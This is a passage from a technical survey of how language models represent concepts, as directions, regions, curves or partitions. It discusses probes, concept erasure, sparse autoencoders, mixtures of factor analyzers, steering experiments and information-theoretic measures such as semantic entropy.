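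Results like this are called identifiability results because they show how much of a model's interior is determined by its outputs. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a 2024 "all-or-none" theorem of this kind. Under certain conditions, either all models with the same output distribution have a given linear property or none do. The theorem doesn't establish which is the case, and the output distributions of separately trained models never match exactly.

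In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give reasons to expect concepts to be directions. They assume that each next token has a definite value for every concept in a set of yes-or-no concepts, while the text so far settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty and leaves gender open. If gender always has the same odds when it is open, then *h* · (*w*(queen) − *w*(king)) and *h* · (*w*(woman) − *w*(man)) both equal the same number for every text that leaves gender open. The two differences therefore have the same component along every direction spanned by the *h* vectors of those texts.

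A second result doesn't assume constant odds, which are unrealistic because the odds of a female word vary with the context. When the text settles the gender, training pushes the probability of the wrong word towards zero, and the gap between the two words' scores keeps growing. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers in small steps, then tends towards the direction that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair of words, so the differences within the pairs become parallel. The proof holds the activations fixed and uses a simplified training objective.

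Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a formula for the whole activation:

*h* ≈ *A* · [log p(z₁ | text), …, log p(zₖ | text)] + *b*

Each *z* is an attribute such as tense or topic. The brackets list the log-probability of each value of each attribute, *A* is a matrix, and *b* is a constant. Each column of *A* is a direction, and each log-probability multiplies one column. One of these would be log p(open | text), which is 0 when the text makes it certain the door is open and −0.69 when the probability is one half. Activations would then represent degrees of confidence, much like the belief states of the last section, but as logarithms and with the attributes mixed together.

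The derivation assumes that text comes from such attributes, that the next token depends on earlier text only through them, and that the model has learned the correct probabilities. It also needs three conditions:

- The output vectors differ enough to span the whole space.
- The text so far leaves almost no uncertainty about the attributes.
- Any two tokens, taken alone, imply nearly the same probabilities for the attributes.

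The first condition is mild. The second fails for the prompt "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which leaves the gender open. The third contradicts the model of Jiang and colleagues, in which "king" and "queen" imply opposite genders with certainty. The two theories therefore derive directions from incompatible assumptions and can't both accurately describe the same network.

Both theories also concern only the final layer. In the experiments that Lee and colleagues survey, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, for instance at the 15th of 28, and nobody has explained why. Neither theory predicts which concepts will fail to be directions. One clue is that linear relations tend to appear between words that often occur together in the training text. For example, the relation between countries and their capitals is linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives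 is not.

### Two directions for the same concept

In the table of door sentences, the first number alone also separates open from shut, with a threshold of 3. The directions (1, 0) and (3, −1) therefore give the same two classes, but removing them has different effects. Removing (1, 0) leaves the second number, which is 1 and 3 for the open sentences and 2 and 4 for the shut ones, so a threshold of 1.5 still classifies three of the four correctly. Removing (3, −1) leaves only the position along the perpendicular direction (1, 3), where both English sentences score 7 and both French ones score 14, whether the door is open or shut.

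*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines four measures that capture such differences, for a direction or any larger subspace proposed for a concept. Each measure requires training a new probe, either on the subspace or on what remains after removing it. The last two columns give the values for the door example, with language as the other concept.

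| Measure | What it records | (1, 0) | (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept inside the subspace | 100% | 100% |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept in what remains | 75% | 50% |
| Purity | Error rate for the other concept inside the subspace | 25% | 25% |
| Interference | Error rate for the other concept in what remains | 0% | 0% |

High retention and purity are good, as are low leakage and interference. Here 50% leakage is no better than guessing.

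Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to BERT, an older model that predicts hidden words rather than the next word. The texts were short biographies labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. One method used the weights of a logistic regression probe. The other was LEACE, a method designed for concept erasure, which changes activations so that no linear probe can recover a concept. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes the activation's component along the difference of means. "Ideal" is the best value theoretically possible, though retention can slightly exceed it because probes on small subspaces sometimes generalise better.

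| | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Gender, ideal | 99.1% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Profession, ideal | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |

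Both methods found a direction from which a probe could read gender almost perfectly. A new probe still identified gender 98.7% of the time after the first method's direction was removed, but did little better than guessing after the second's was removed. BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, and a direction that fully captures a concept may not be the only one that does.

Erasing one concept can also damage others. After LEACE removed the profession subspace, the error rate for gender rose from 0.9% to 15.1%. Some overlap is unavoidable if a profession consists mostly of men or mostly of women. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it. On new biographies, it left a little gender information in the original BERT. It left more in a version fine-tuned to predict professions, where leakage was 68.5%.

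These results count against identifying a concept with one particular direction. They are less of a problem for identifying it with a class of texts, because both gender directions sort the biographies almost identically. A text's gender label seems better determined than the direction that carries it. Anyone who speaks of "the gender direction" therefore has to say whether it is used to read gender, remove it or change the model's output.

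### Dictionaries that split and absorb concepts

This problem is harder for sparse autoencoders, because they have to find thousands of directions at once without labels. Yao and colleagues note that if one mixes the directions in a dictionary and undoes the mixing in the coefficients, the weighted sums of the directions stay the same. A penalty on the total size of the coefficients rules out most such mixtures, but the dictionary with the lowest penalty may not be the one a person would choose.

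Suppose a model represents hierarchies as Park and colleagues propose. Let *a*, *m* and *r* be perpendicular directions of length one for "animal", "what makes an animal a mammal" and "what makes an animal a bird". Texts about mammals have the activation *a* + *m* and texts about birds have *a* + *r*. Two dictionaries, both with directions of length one, can reproduce these activations exactly:

| Dictionary | Coefficients for a mammal text | Total size |
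|---|---|---|
| *a*, *m*, *r* | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| *a*, (*a* + *m*)/√2, (*a* + *r*)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training leads to the second dictionary because its total is smaller. In that dictionary, the direction *a* still looks like "animal", but it is active only for animals that are neither mammals nor birds. For mammals and birds, only the more specific directions are active. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who used *a* to sort texts would put dogs and sparrows among the non-animals.

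The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary has only one direction, and mammals and birds are equally common, the best choice lies halfway between *a* + *m* and *a* + *r* and responds equally to both. With two, the penalty favours replacing this general direction with one for mammals and another for birds, which is called feature splitting. The autoencoders in the last section that divided a circle into arcs split a continuous quantity in a similar way. Neither dictionary size is more correct, so counting a dictionary's directions doesn't tell us how many concepts the model has.

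Liu, Gao and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with their own method, which applies the sparsity penalty to estimated probabilities. They scored both by correlation with supervised probes for the 27 concepts that Park, Choe and Veitch had used. The best version of the new method reached correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the sparse autoencoders. When two words differed in only one concept, fewer components changed in the new method than in the sparse autoencoders. However, the correlation test favours the new method, because the probes estimate the log-probabilities it was built to recover. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new method's advantage was not statistically significant. Liu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit the same activations equally well, which is a problem for both methods.

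Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point to the effects that directions have on a model's output. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model's output towards the bridge. A direction can have such an effect even if another dictionary would divide the same activations differently. Theorems also guarantee a unique sparse dictionary under certain conditions, but limited data and imperfect training often mean those conditions aren't met. Park and colleagues suggest building the hierarchy into the method, with one direction for "animal" and separate ones for the differences between "animal" and each kind of animal. This would produce the first dictionary in the table, so the method needs a penalty that is no higher when a mammal is described in two parts.

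## Is a concept a region of activation space?

A direction has no end, so an activation counts as open however far it lies along the line from shut to open, even far beyond the range that real sentences produce. A region, by contrast, has a boundary, and often a centre where the best examples lie. The proposal that concepts are regions comes from research on human thought, and several groups have recently tested versions of it on neural networks.

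### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors describes concepts with a space whose axes are qualities such as hue, weight or sweetness. Each object is a point, similar objects lie close together, and a concept is a region. According to Hernández Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors requires natural properties to be convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so any shade between two shades of red is also red. This excludes arbitrary regions, such as one containing only two shades of purple and one of green.

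Prototypes give one reason to expect this. Suppose each colour word has a best example, and people name a new shade after the nearest one. A point *x* is nearer to prototype *p* than to prototype *q* when

‖*x* − *p*‖² < ‖*x* − *q*‖², which simplifies to 2*x* · (*p* − *q*) > ‖*p*‖² − ‖*q*‖²

The squares of *x* cancel, so the border between two prototypes is flat. Each colour's region is what remains after a few flat cuts, so it is always convex.

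The argument assumes ordinary distances that count equally for every prototype, and Hernández Conde objects that nothing guarantees this. If two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 3, and distances from the first count double, the first prototype's region runs from −3 to 1. The second prototype's region is everything on either side of that, so it is in two pieces. Gärdenfors has replied that only evidence can show whether people's concepts are like this.

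Convex regions can also include too much. *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* gives the example of a region for "child" in a space of ages and heights, which may include a one-year-old who is 1.50 metres tall. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* also considers conditions weaker than convexity. A region is star-shaped if straight lines from some central point to all its other points stay inside, and connected if it is in one piece. Many convex regions match no concept anyone would use, so Douven and Gärdenfors (2019) propose in *What are natural concepts?* that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space.

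The axes of a language model's activation space do not correspond to qualities like sweetness. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) tried to recover such qualities by comparing the vector for a food with the vector for "a very sweet food". With an unmodified Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters, the rankings of foods on six tastes scored 53.5 on average. After the model was fine-tuned on other kinds of objects and qualities, the rankings scored 72.6. The fine-tuning was needed to bring the descriptions and the foods into the same part of the space. The method produced a direction for each quality but no borders between concepts.

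### From regions to classes of sentences

Regions that don't overlap and together fill activation space sort sentences into classes, according to where their activations fall.

With only two prototypes, dividing the space into regions is the same as using a direction with a threshold. In the door example of the last section, the average activations were (4.5, 2) for the open sentences and (1.5, 3) for the shut ones. If we use these as prototypes, the formula above puts a sentence in the open region when *x* · (3, −1) is greater than 6.5. The difference of means gave the same direction and threshold. The two accounts differ when there are three prototypes that don't lie on a line, because the three regions meet at a point, while thresholds along a single direction can only cut the space into parallel strips.

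Overlapping regions don't partition activation space, because sharing a region, like being similar, isn't transitive. Fuzzy regions don't either, since an activation may belong to Open to degree 0.6 and to Shut to degree 0.4. Assigning each activation to the region where its degree of membership is highest restores a partition, but treats degrees of 0.6 and 0.99 alike.

### A map of two language models

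Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into fuzzy regions, using a statistical method from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analyzers. It describes an activation *h* in region *k* as

*h* = μₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + noise

Here μₖ is the centre of the region. The columns of *W*ₖ are a few directions along which activations in that region vary most, and *z* lists how far *h* lies along each. An activation about films might lie in the film region, somewhat towards detective stories. Each region has its own directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses one dictionary of directions for the whole space.

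The method treats every region as a Gaussian cloud, dense at the centre and thinner further out. Adding up the clouds gives a probability density for all activations:

p(*h*) = Σₖ πₖ N(*h*; μₖ, *W*ₖ*W*ₖᵀ + Ψ)

N is the Gaussian density, πₖ is the share of activations that belong to region *k*, and Ψ is the variance of the noise. Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that *h* came from each region, which is the degree to which *h* belongs to that region.

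Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve mixtures, at two layers of each model, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations from general text for each mixture. Every region has ten directions, so when one region clearly fits best, an activation of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B reduces to the name of that region and ten coordinates. Rotating the ten directions within the subspace they span leaves the cloud unchanged, so only the subspace is meaningful.

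Some regions were broad and covered a theme, such as films. Moving Llama's activations towards the centre of the film region made words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and moving them along one of the region's directions favoured "detective" and "spy". Other regions were narrow, such as one that contained the token "National" in different contexts, with separate directions for sports leagues and political bodies. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

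Broad concepts usually took up more than one region. "Happiness" and "surprise", for example, had neighbouring regions in a larger area for emotions. A language model checked whether 670 regions, taken from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, shared a theme with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. If "emotion" is a concept in these models, it is therefore a union of regions, and that union need not be convex.

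Even a single region need not be convex if the method assigns each activation to its most probable region. Suppose two Gaussian clouds on a line have the same centre and overall weight, but standard deviations of 1 and 3. The narrow cloud is more probable within about 1.57 of the centre, and the broad one is more probable on both sides, so the broad cloud's region is in two separate pieces. Because regions differ in width, the method in effect measures distance differently for each, as Hernández Conde described.

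The mixtures gave simpler descriptions than sparse autoencoders. When Shafran and colleagues broke 50 activations into parts with each method, the parts that made sense in context accounted for 96% of the total length for the mixtures and 29% for the sparse autoencoders. But the tests differed. For the mixtures, students judged whether an activation's position within its region matched that of similar texts, while a language model checked the sparse autoencoders' directions against existing labels, some of which may be poor.

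With 32,000 regions, the mixtures reconstructed activations better than sparse autoencoders at two of the four layers and worse at the other two. Using only the centre of the nearest cluster gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as using centres and directions together, so an activation's position within its region carries information.

### Finding a variable and changing it

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether regions help locate information that a model uses. For one benchmark, they looked for the part of an activation that represents a place's continent, language or country. They replaced it with the corresponding part of another place's activation and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. For the second benchmark, they did the same with the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

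| | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture of regions | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
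| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions of greatest variation. Masking uses labelled examples to learn which numbers in the activation to replace, and DAS (distributed alignment search) uses them to learn a whole subspace. The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder every time and masking five times out of eight, but it beat DAS only on continents.

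The comparison with sparse autoencoders gives the mixtures an advantage, though, because the researchers trained small new mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own texts, whereas the sparse autoencoders had learned from general text. The results on places also don't show that regions are necessary. A single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions for the entire space, did just as well, and so did the mixture's centres without any directions.

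The results were different for answer position, where the single factor analyzer scored about 35% on both models. On Gemma, the centres alone scored 39%, compared with 80.2% for the full mixture. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder variables need local structure. But PCA doesn't divide the space into regions either, and it scored 77.9% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. The single factor analyzer may therefore have failed because it had too few directions, not because it had only one region.

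For steering, they moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

*h′* = (1 − α)*h* + αμₖ

A language model rated continuations of the prompt "I think that" for fluency and for how well they matched the region's description. On Gemma, the median score for regions was about twice that for sparse autoencoder directions. On Llama it was about a third higher, although the result was weaker at the earlier of the two layers. Regions also scored higher than differences of means in most settings. A supervised method that learns a steering direction and naming the concept in the prompt both did better than regions.

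In a smaller test on Gemma, moving the activation towards a region's centre gave a mean score of 0.24, while adding the centre to the activation gave 0.12. For sparse autoencoder directions, adding worked slightly better, at 0.195 against 0.177. We would expect this if a region's centre is a place in the space and a sparse autoencoder direction is not. However, the judge rated each region or direction against its own description, so the scores for regions and directions were not for the same concepts.

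### Circles and other curves

A cloud around a centre describes some concepts poorly. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. When they changed the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday changed too. A circle is connected, but it is neither convex nor star-shaped. The point halfway between two days on opposite sides of the circle lies near its centre and represents no day.

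A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Alexander Modell and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the cosine between two activations can reflect the distance between them along a manifold, so that the manifold's shape matches the relations within the concept. In the same year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line of text along a curve. The model uses the position on this curve to determine when to start a new line.

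Curves and regions can describe the same activations. Each day of the week may have its own small, convex region, and the seven regions may form a ring. A mixture of factor analyzers can cover this ring with short, nearly flat pieces. "Tuesday" would then be a region, and "day of the week" a curve through several regions. But the mixture doesn't specify the order of the pieces, which is much of the information the model needs about days of the week.

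### Drawing samples from a concept

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared these shapes on the same task, using six concepts with many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They reasoned that if a shape captures the concept "animal", points drawn from it should make a model write about many different animals and nothing else. They moved activations towards randomly drawn points while the model answered unrelated prompts. A second model rated the answers for relevance to the concept, fluency and how well they followed the prompt. The researchers also scored diversity, using the entropy of the members and categories that appeared.

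The table gives results for Gemma-3-1B, averaged over the concepts. All scores run from 0 to 2, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the four.

| Points drawn from | Concept | Diversity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference of means) | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Several sparse autoencoder directions | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| A round cloud at the concept's centre | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
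| One region of a mixture | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| A subspace through the concept's centre | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| None (the prompt names the concept) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The subspace in the fifth row comes from the differences between the averages of the concept's members, such as "dog" and "sparrow". Four other ways of finding a subspace scored from 1.54 to 1.58. Appapogu and colleagues call these subspaces affine, meaning they need not pass through the origin. Their position mattered a great deal. When the researchers moved the same subspaces to the origin, the scores fell on all four models they tested. On Gemma-3-1B, even the round cloud, which has the right centre but no preferred directions, came close to the mixture. It did much worse on the other three models, so the directions were important there too.

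Appapogu and colleagues turned affine subspaces into regions in their test, although they present them as an alternative to regions. A subspace extends without limit, so they drew points from a Gaussian cloud around its centre. This gives a centre with a few directions of spread, which is exactly what a single factor analyzer describes. The best-performing shape was therefore a region fitted to examples of the concept.

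The mixture was at a disadvantage because it had learned from general text and the researchers used only the region that best matched each concept. If broad concepts span several regions, as Shafran and colleagues found, one region for "animal" would miss many animals. Even so, the mixture produced the most mentions of countries that were not among the examples, 65 compared with 36 for the best subspace. On the larger models, naming the concept in the prompt generally worked better than any intervention.

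For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve through the averages of the seven days. On Gemma-3-27B, points on the curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.84 for the best subspace and 1.87 for the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the curve scored 1.71 and the best subspace 1.81. This is surprising if the concept is strictly a curve, because points drawn from a cloud mostly lie off the curve, some of them in the middle where there is no day, yet they still made the model write about a good range of days. The model's later layers may turn any nearby point into some day. In that case, the set of activations that make the model write about days would be fuller, and perhaps closer to convex, than the set that occurs when it reads about them.

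### The model's regions or the method's?

A mixture model with 8,000 regions will divide almost any data into 8,000 regions. If we scattered points evenly over a square, the method would still divide the square into patches of similar points. Regions that people can label are therefore weak evidence that the language model has borders there, much as the triangles that Levinson found in Gemma were weak evidence of belief states.

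No particular number of regions stands out in the results. Adding regions improved reconstruction but did not consistently improve steering. Shafran and colleagues suggest that extra regions may mainly split broad concepts, as also happens with larger sparse autoencoders. The results also depend on where the centres start. When they started at randomly chosen activations instead of the centres of clusters, the final centres were about a third further apart on average. With entirely random starting positions, the method often reached a poor solution.

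Some of the pattern seems to come from the models. The same method with the same number of regions gave mostly narrow regions in Gemma and mostly broad ones in Llama, so the fitting procedure alone can't explain the difference. A stricter check would be to fit the mixture several times from different starting points and keep only the borders that reappear.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, grouped activations by word instead of clustering them. They call the activations of one word in many contexts a point cloud, and they compared these clouds across 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. Positions in different models aren't directly comparable, so they compared patterns of similarity, such as whether two words that are close in one model are also close in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement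 stayed above 0.7 at most depths for most of the model pairs they show. It was lower when they scrambled the contexts, and also between language models and older word vectors built from co-occurrence.

They also measured how context moves a word:

φ(*w*, context) = activation of *w* in the context − activation of *w* in a neutral sentence

The neutral sentence for "dog" was "Thinking of the following concept: dog." One of the five other contexts asked for a typical situation involving a dog. The best single direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in how words moved from the neutral sentence to the other contexts, so context did not simply shift every word the same way. Concrete words tended to move in more similar directions than abstract ones, though the correlations were modest (−0.21 to −0.41). The relations among movements in one model also helped predict the movements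 of other words in three different models, much better than chance.

A pattern that recurs in separately trained models can't be an accident of one clustering run. But three of the 23 models are smaller versions derived from a fourth, and all the texts were in English. The study also leaves open whether the clouds are regions in Gärdenfors's sense, because clouds can share a pattern of similarities without having edges, being separate from one another or being convex. Grouping by word is also a choice, and it puts river banks and savings banks in the same cloud.

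### What convexity adds

Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, start by defining a concept as any set of data points, of any shape. They treat a set of texts and the corresponding set of activations as interchangeable, citing a result that different texts produce different activations. They then ask which sets can be marked off using the directions of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a threshold that divides the space in two.

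The answers depend on the convex hull of a set, which is the smallest convex region that contains it.

| Task | Possible exactly when |
|---|---|
| Separate a concept from everything else with one direction | The hull of the concept and the hull of everything else don't touch |
| Separate it with several directions together | Nothing else lies in the hull of the concept |
| Fit it as closely as one likes, including places with no data | The concept itself is convex |

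Suppose sentences about doors lie along a line from shut through ajar to open. Isolating "ajar" takes two thresholds, one to exclude "shut" and one to exclude "open", because other sentences lie on both sides of it. In general, the points that satisfy several such thresholds at once form a convex region. Directions and convex regions are therefore closely related, since one can build the region out of directions.

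The construction can require many directions. Zhang and colleagues show that for a convex concept with a smooth border in *r* dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to *m*^(−2/(*r*−1)), where *m* is the number of directions. In three dimensions, halving the error takes twice as many directions. In ten dimensions, the limit Shafran and colleagues set for each region, it takes about 23 times as many. If the concept isn't convex, some error generally remains no matter how many directions one uses.

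The test of the theory used points in a plane, not a language model. For one concept partly surrounded by others, the best single direction in a sparse autoencoder scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and four directions together scored 0.85. Trained autoencoders don't necessarily contain the directions that the theorems require.

In a real model, separating a concept's activations from those of other texts would be little evidence of the concept's shape. As with probes, a few hundred activations in 4,096 dimensions can be separated under almost any labelling. If a concept is convex, any point between two instances is also an instance, including points nobody has observed. Researchers can test this by moving an activation to the midpoint between two examples and watching the output. Convexity also has to be claimed for a particular layer, because each layer applies a nonlinear function,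 and a set of texts can occupy a convex region at one layer and a non-convex region at the next.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers produce convex shapes by design, although their evidence comes from DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so each head's output lies in the convex hull of the vectors it mixes, and the outputs of all the heads are added together. Fel and colleagues propose that each activation is a sum of points from several convex shapes. For example, one point might place it as a rabbit among animals and another as brown among colours. The corners of the shapes, which they call archetypes, play the role of Gärdenfors's prototypes.

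Language models use the same kind of attention, so the first step holds for them too. But the vectors that a head averages come from the current input, so they change with every text or image. Their convex hull could be a fixed region for a concept only if something else kept its corners in the same places across inputs.

Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Within a single image, mixtures of about ten archetypes reconstructed the activations at least as well as a sparse autoencoder did. They also found that straight lines between two activations quickly left the area where real activations lie, while paths with bends could stay close to it. This finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the proposal, because a sum of convex shapes is convex and would contain the straight line between any two of its points. It fits better with a version in which different inputs use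 different selections of shapes, which Fel and colleagues allow.

Fel and colleagues also prove that the shapes are generally impossible to recover from one layer's activations alone. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions. Someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether the model had combined three concepts with two extremes each or two concepts with three extremes each. They suggest looking at the attention weights and the earlier layers, where the parts may still be separate.

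## How many bits does a concept carry?

Classes of sentences, continuation distributions, directions and regions can all sort texts into groups. Information theory can measure any such sorting on one scale, whatever produced it. In 1948 Claude Shannon proposed to measure the output of a source by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to say which of several outcomes occurred:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

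The sum runs over the outcomes, and *p* is the probability of each. Eight equally likely sentences have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one out. The exact wording of a door sentence carries those 3 bits. Grouping the sentences by both content and language gives four classes, so a sentence's class carries 2 bits. Whether the sentence is true carries 1 bit.

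Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(*X*; *C*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *C*)

Let *X* be the sentence and *C* its truth class. The uncertainty about *X* starts at 3 bits. Someone who learns that the door is open still has four sentences to choose from, which is 2 bits, so learning the class gives 1 bit of information about *X*. This is also the entropy of *C*. The two quantities are equal for every partition because a sentence determines its class.

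The number of bits also depends on the probabilities. If the source described an open door nine times out of ten, the truth classes would contain the same sentences as before but carry only 0.47 bits.

### Different concepts with the same number of bits

Sorting the door sentences by language also gives 1 bit, and so does sorting them by affirmative or negative wording. There are 35 ways to split eight sentences into two groups of four, each carrying 1 bit, and most match nothing anyone would call a concept. The entropy of a partition measures how finely it divides the sentences, not which sentences it groups together.

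Mutual information between two partitions is a more specific measure. Truth and language share 0 bits, because learning that a sentence is French leaves "open" and "shut" equally likely. Truth shares 1 bit with the finer partition by both content and language. But this comparison works only if someone has already specified one of the partitions.

The bits can't simply be added up word by word either. The choice of adjective ("open" or "ouverte" rather than "shut" or "fermée") carries 0 bits about truth, and so does the presence of a negation, but together they carry the full bit. Similarly, someone who examined the numbers in an activation one at a time could find no information about truth even if the numbers carried it together.

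### Semantic entropy

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar partitioned a model's answers by meaning and used the entropy of the partition to estimate when an answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 1.36 bits, but most of it is uncertainty about wording. Grouping the two answers that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits, which the paper calls the semantic entropy.

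Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over the groups.

A smaller model judges entailment, so the grouping comes from outside the model under study, as Soatto and colleagues argued it must. The smaller model reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim and can't entail a full sentence. Its judgments agreed with human labels about 93% of the time on one dataset and 95% on the other. When the sampling settings made the answers more random, many became nonsense, and agreement fell to 61%.

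The main tests used OPT, a 2022 model with 30 billion parameters. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and CoQA contains questions about a passage the model can read. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure of uncertainty | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
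| Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Grouping answers by meaning improved on the adjusted entropy by only two or three hundredths. On TriviaQA, counting the groups did almost as well. The model gave an average of 1.9 different answers to questions it got right and 3.9 to questions it got wrong.

The test of sameness is not strictly transitive, so the groups can depend on the order of comparison, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar concede. The algorithm compares each new answer with only the first member of each existing group. Suppose the test matches "ajar" with both "open" and "nearly shut", but not those two with each other, and all three answers are equally likely. If "ajar" comes first, all three end up in one group and the entropy is 0. If "open" comes first, "nearly shut" gets its own group and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

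A separate problem is that their formula for sampled answers weights every group equally instead of by its probability. In the Paris example, this would produce 1.74 bits instead of 0.47. The results therefore support the method's ranking of questions by uncertainty more than its measurement of the bits for any one question.

Later researchers have mostly changed the grouping step. Nikitin and colleagues (2024) and Nguyen and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no groups with degrees of similarity between answers, which avoids the dependence on order but no longer divides the answers into separate groups. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, keeps the groups but has people declare them in advance. In Dixon's example, a model reading a patient's record gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15.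 When the prompt is reworded, these become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent care is still 0.60.

The total must still be calibrated before it can be read as the probability that the patient needs urgent care. Dixon does this with a step fitted on cases where the correct probability is known, which might turn 0.60 into 0.51. In tests with two models, on financial text and simulated data, the calibrated probabilities were more accurate than the confidence the models stated when asked. They were mostly stable under paraphrase, but the order of the evidence still affected them. Because Dixon tested the calibrated version, the results don't show how well the original method works on current models.

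### The entropy of predictive states

Predictive states, also called causal states, group histories that give the same predictions about the future. They too form a partition with an entropy, known in computational mechanics as the statistical complexity of the source. It measures how much information an ideal predictor has to store, which is different from how unpredictable the source is. A fair coin produces one bit of randomness per toss, but past tosses don't help predict future ones, so all histories fall into one class and the statistical complexity is 0. The source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit is more predictable, averaging only a third of a bit of randomness per symbol. But a predictor has to store which of the three positions comes next, and that takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

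Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, worked out what is kept when someone merges histories in this way. In their setting, a sender has seen some data and a receiver wants only to predict a specified future. As an example, we can use the two coins from earlier, which land heads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. The table compares five ways of recording the result.

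| Groups of histories | Bits stored | Bits about the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| HH / HT / TH / TT | 1.90 | 0.14 |
| HH / HT or TH / TT | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| HH / anything else | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| HH or TT / HT or TH | 0.90 | 0 |
| All together | 0 | 0 |

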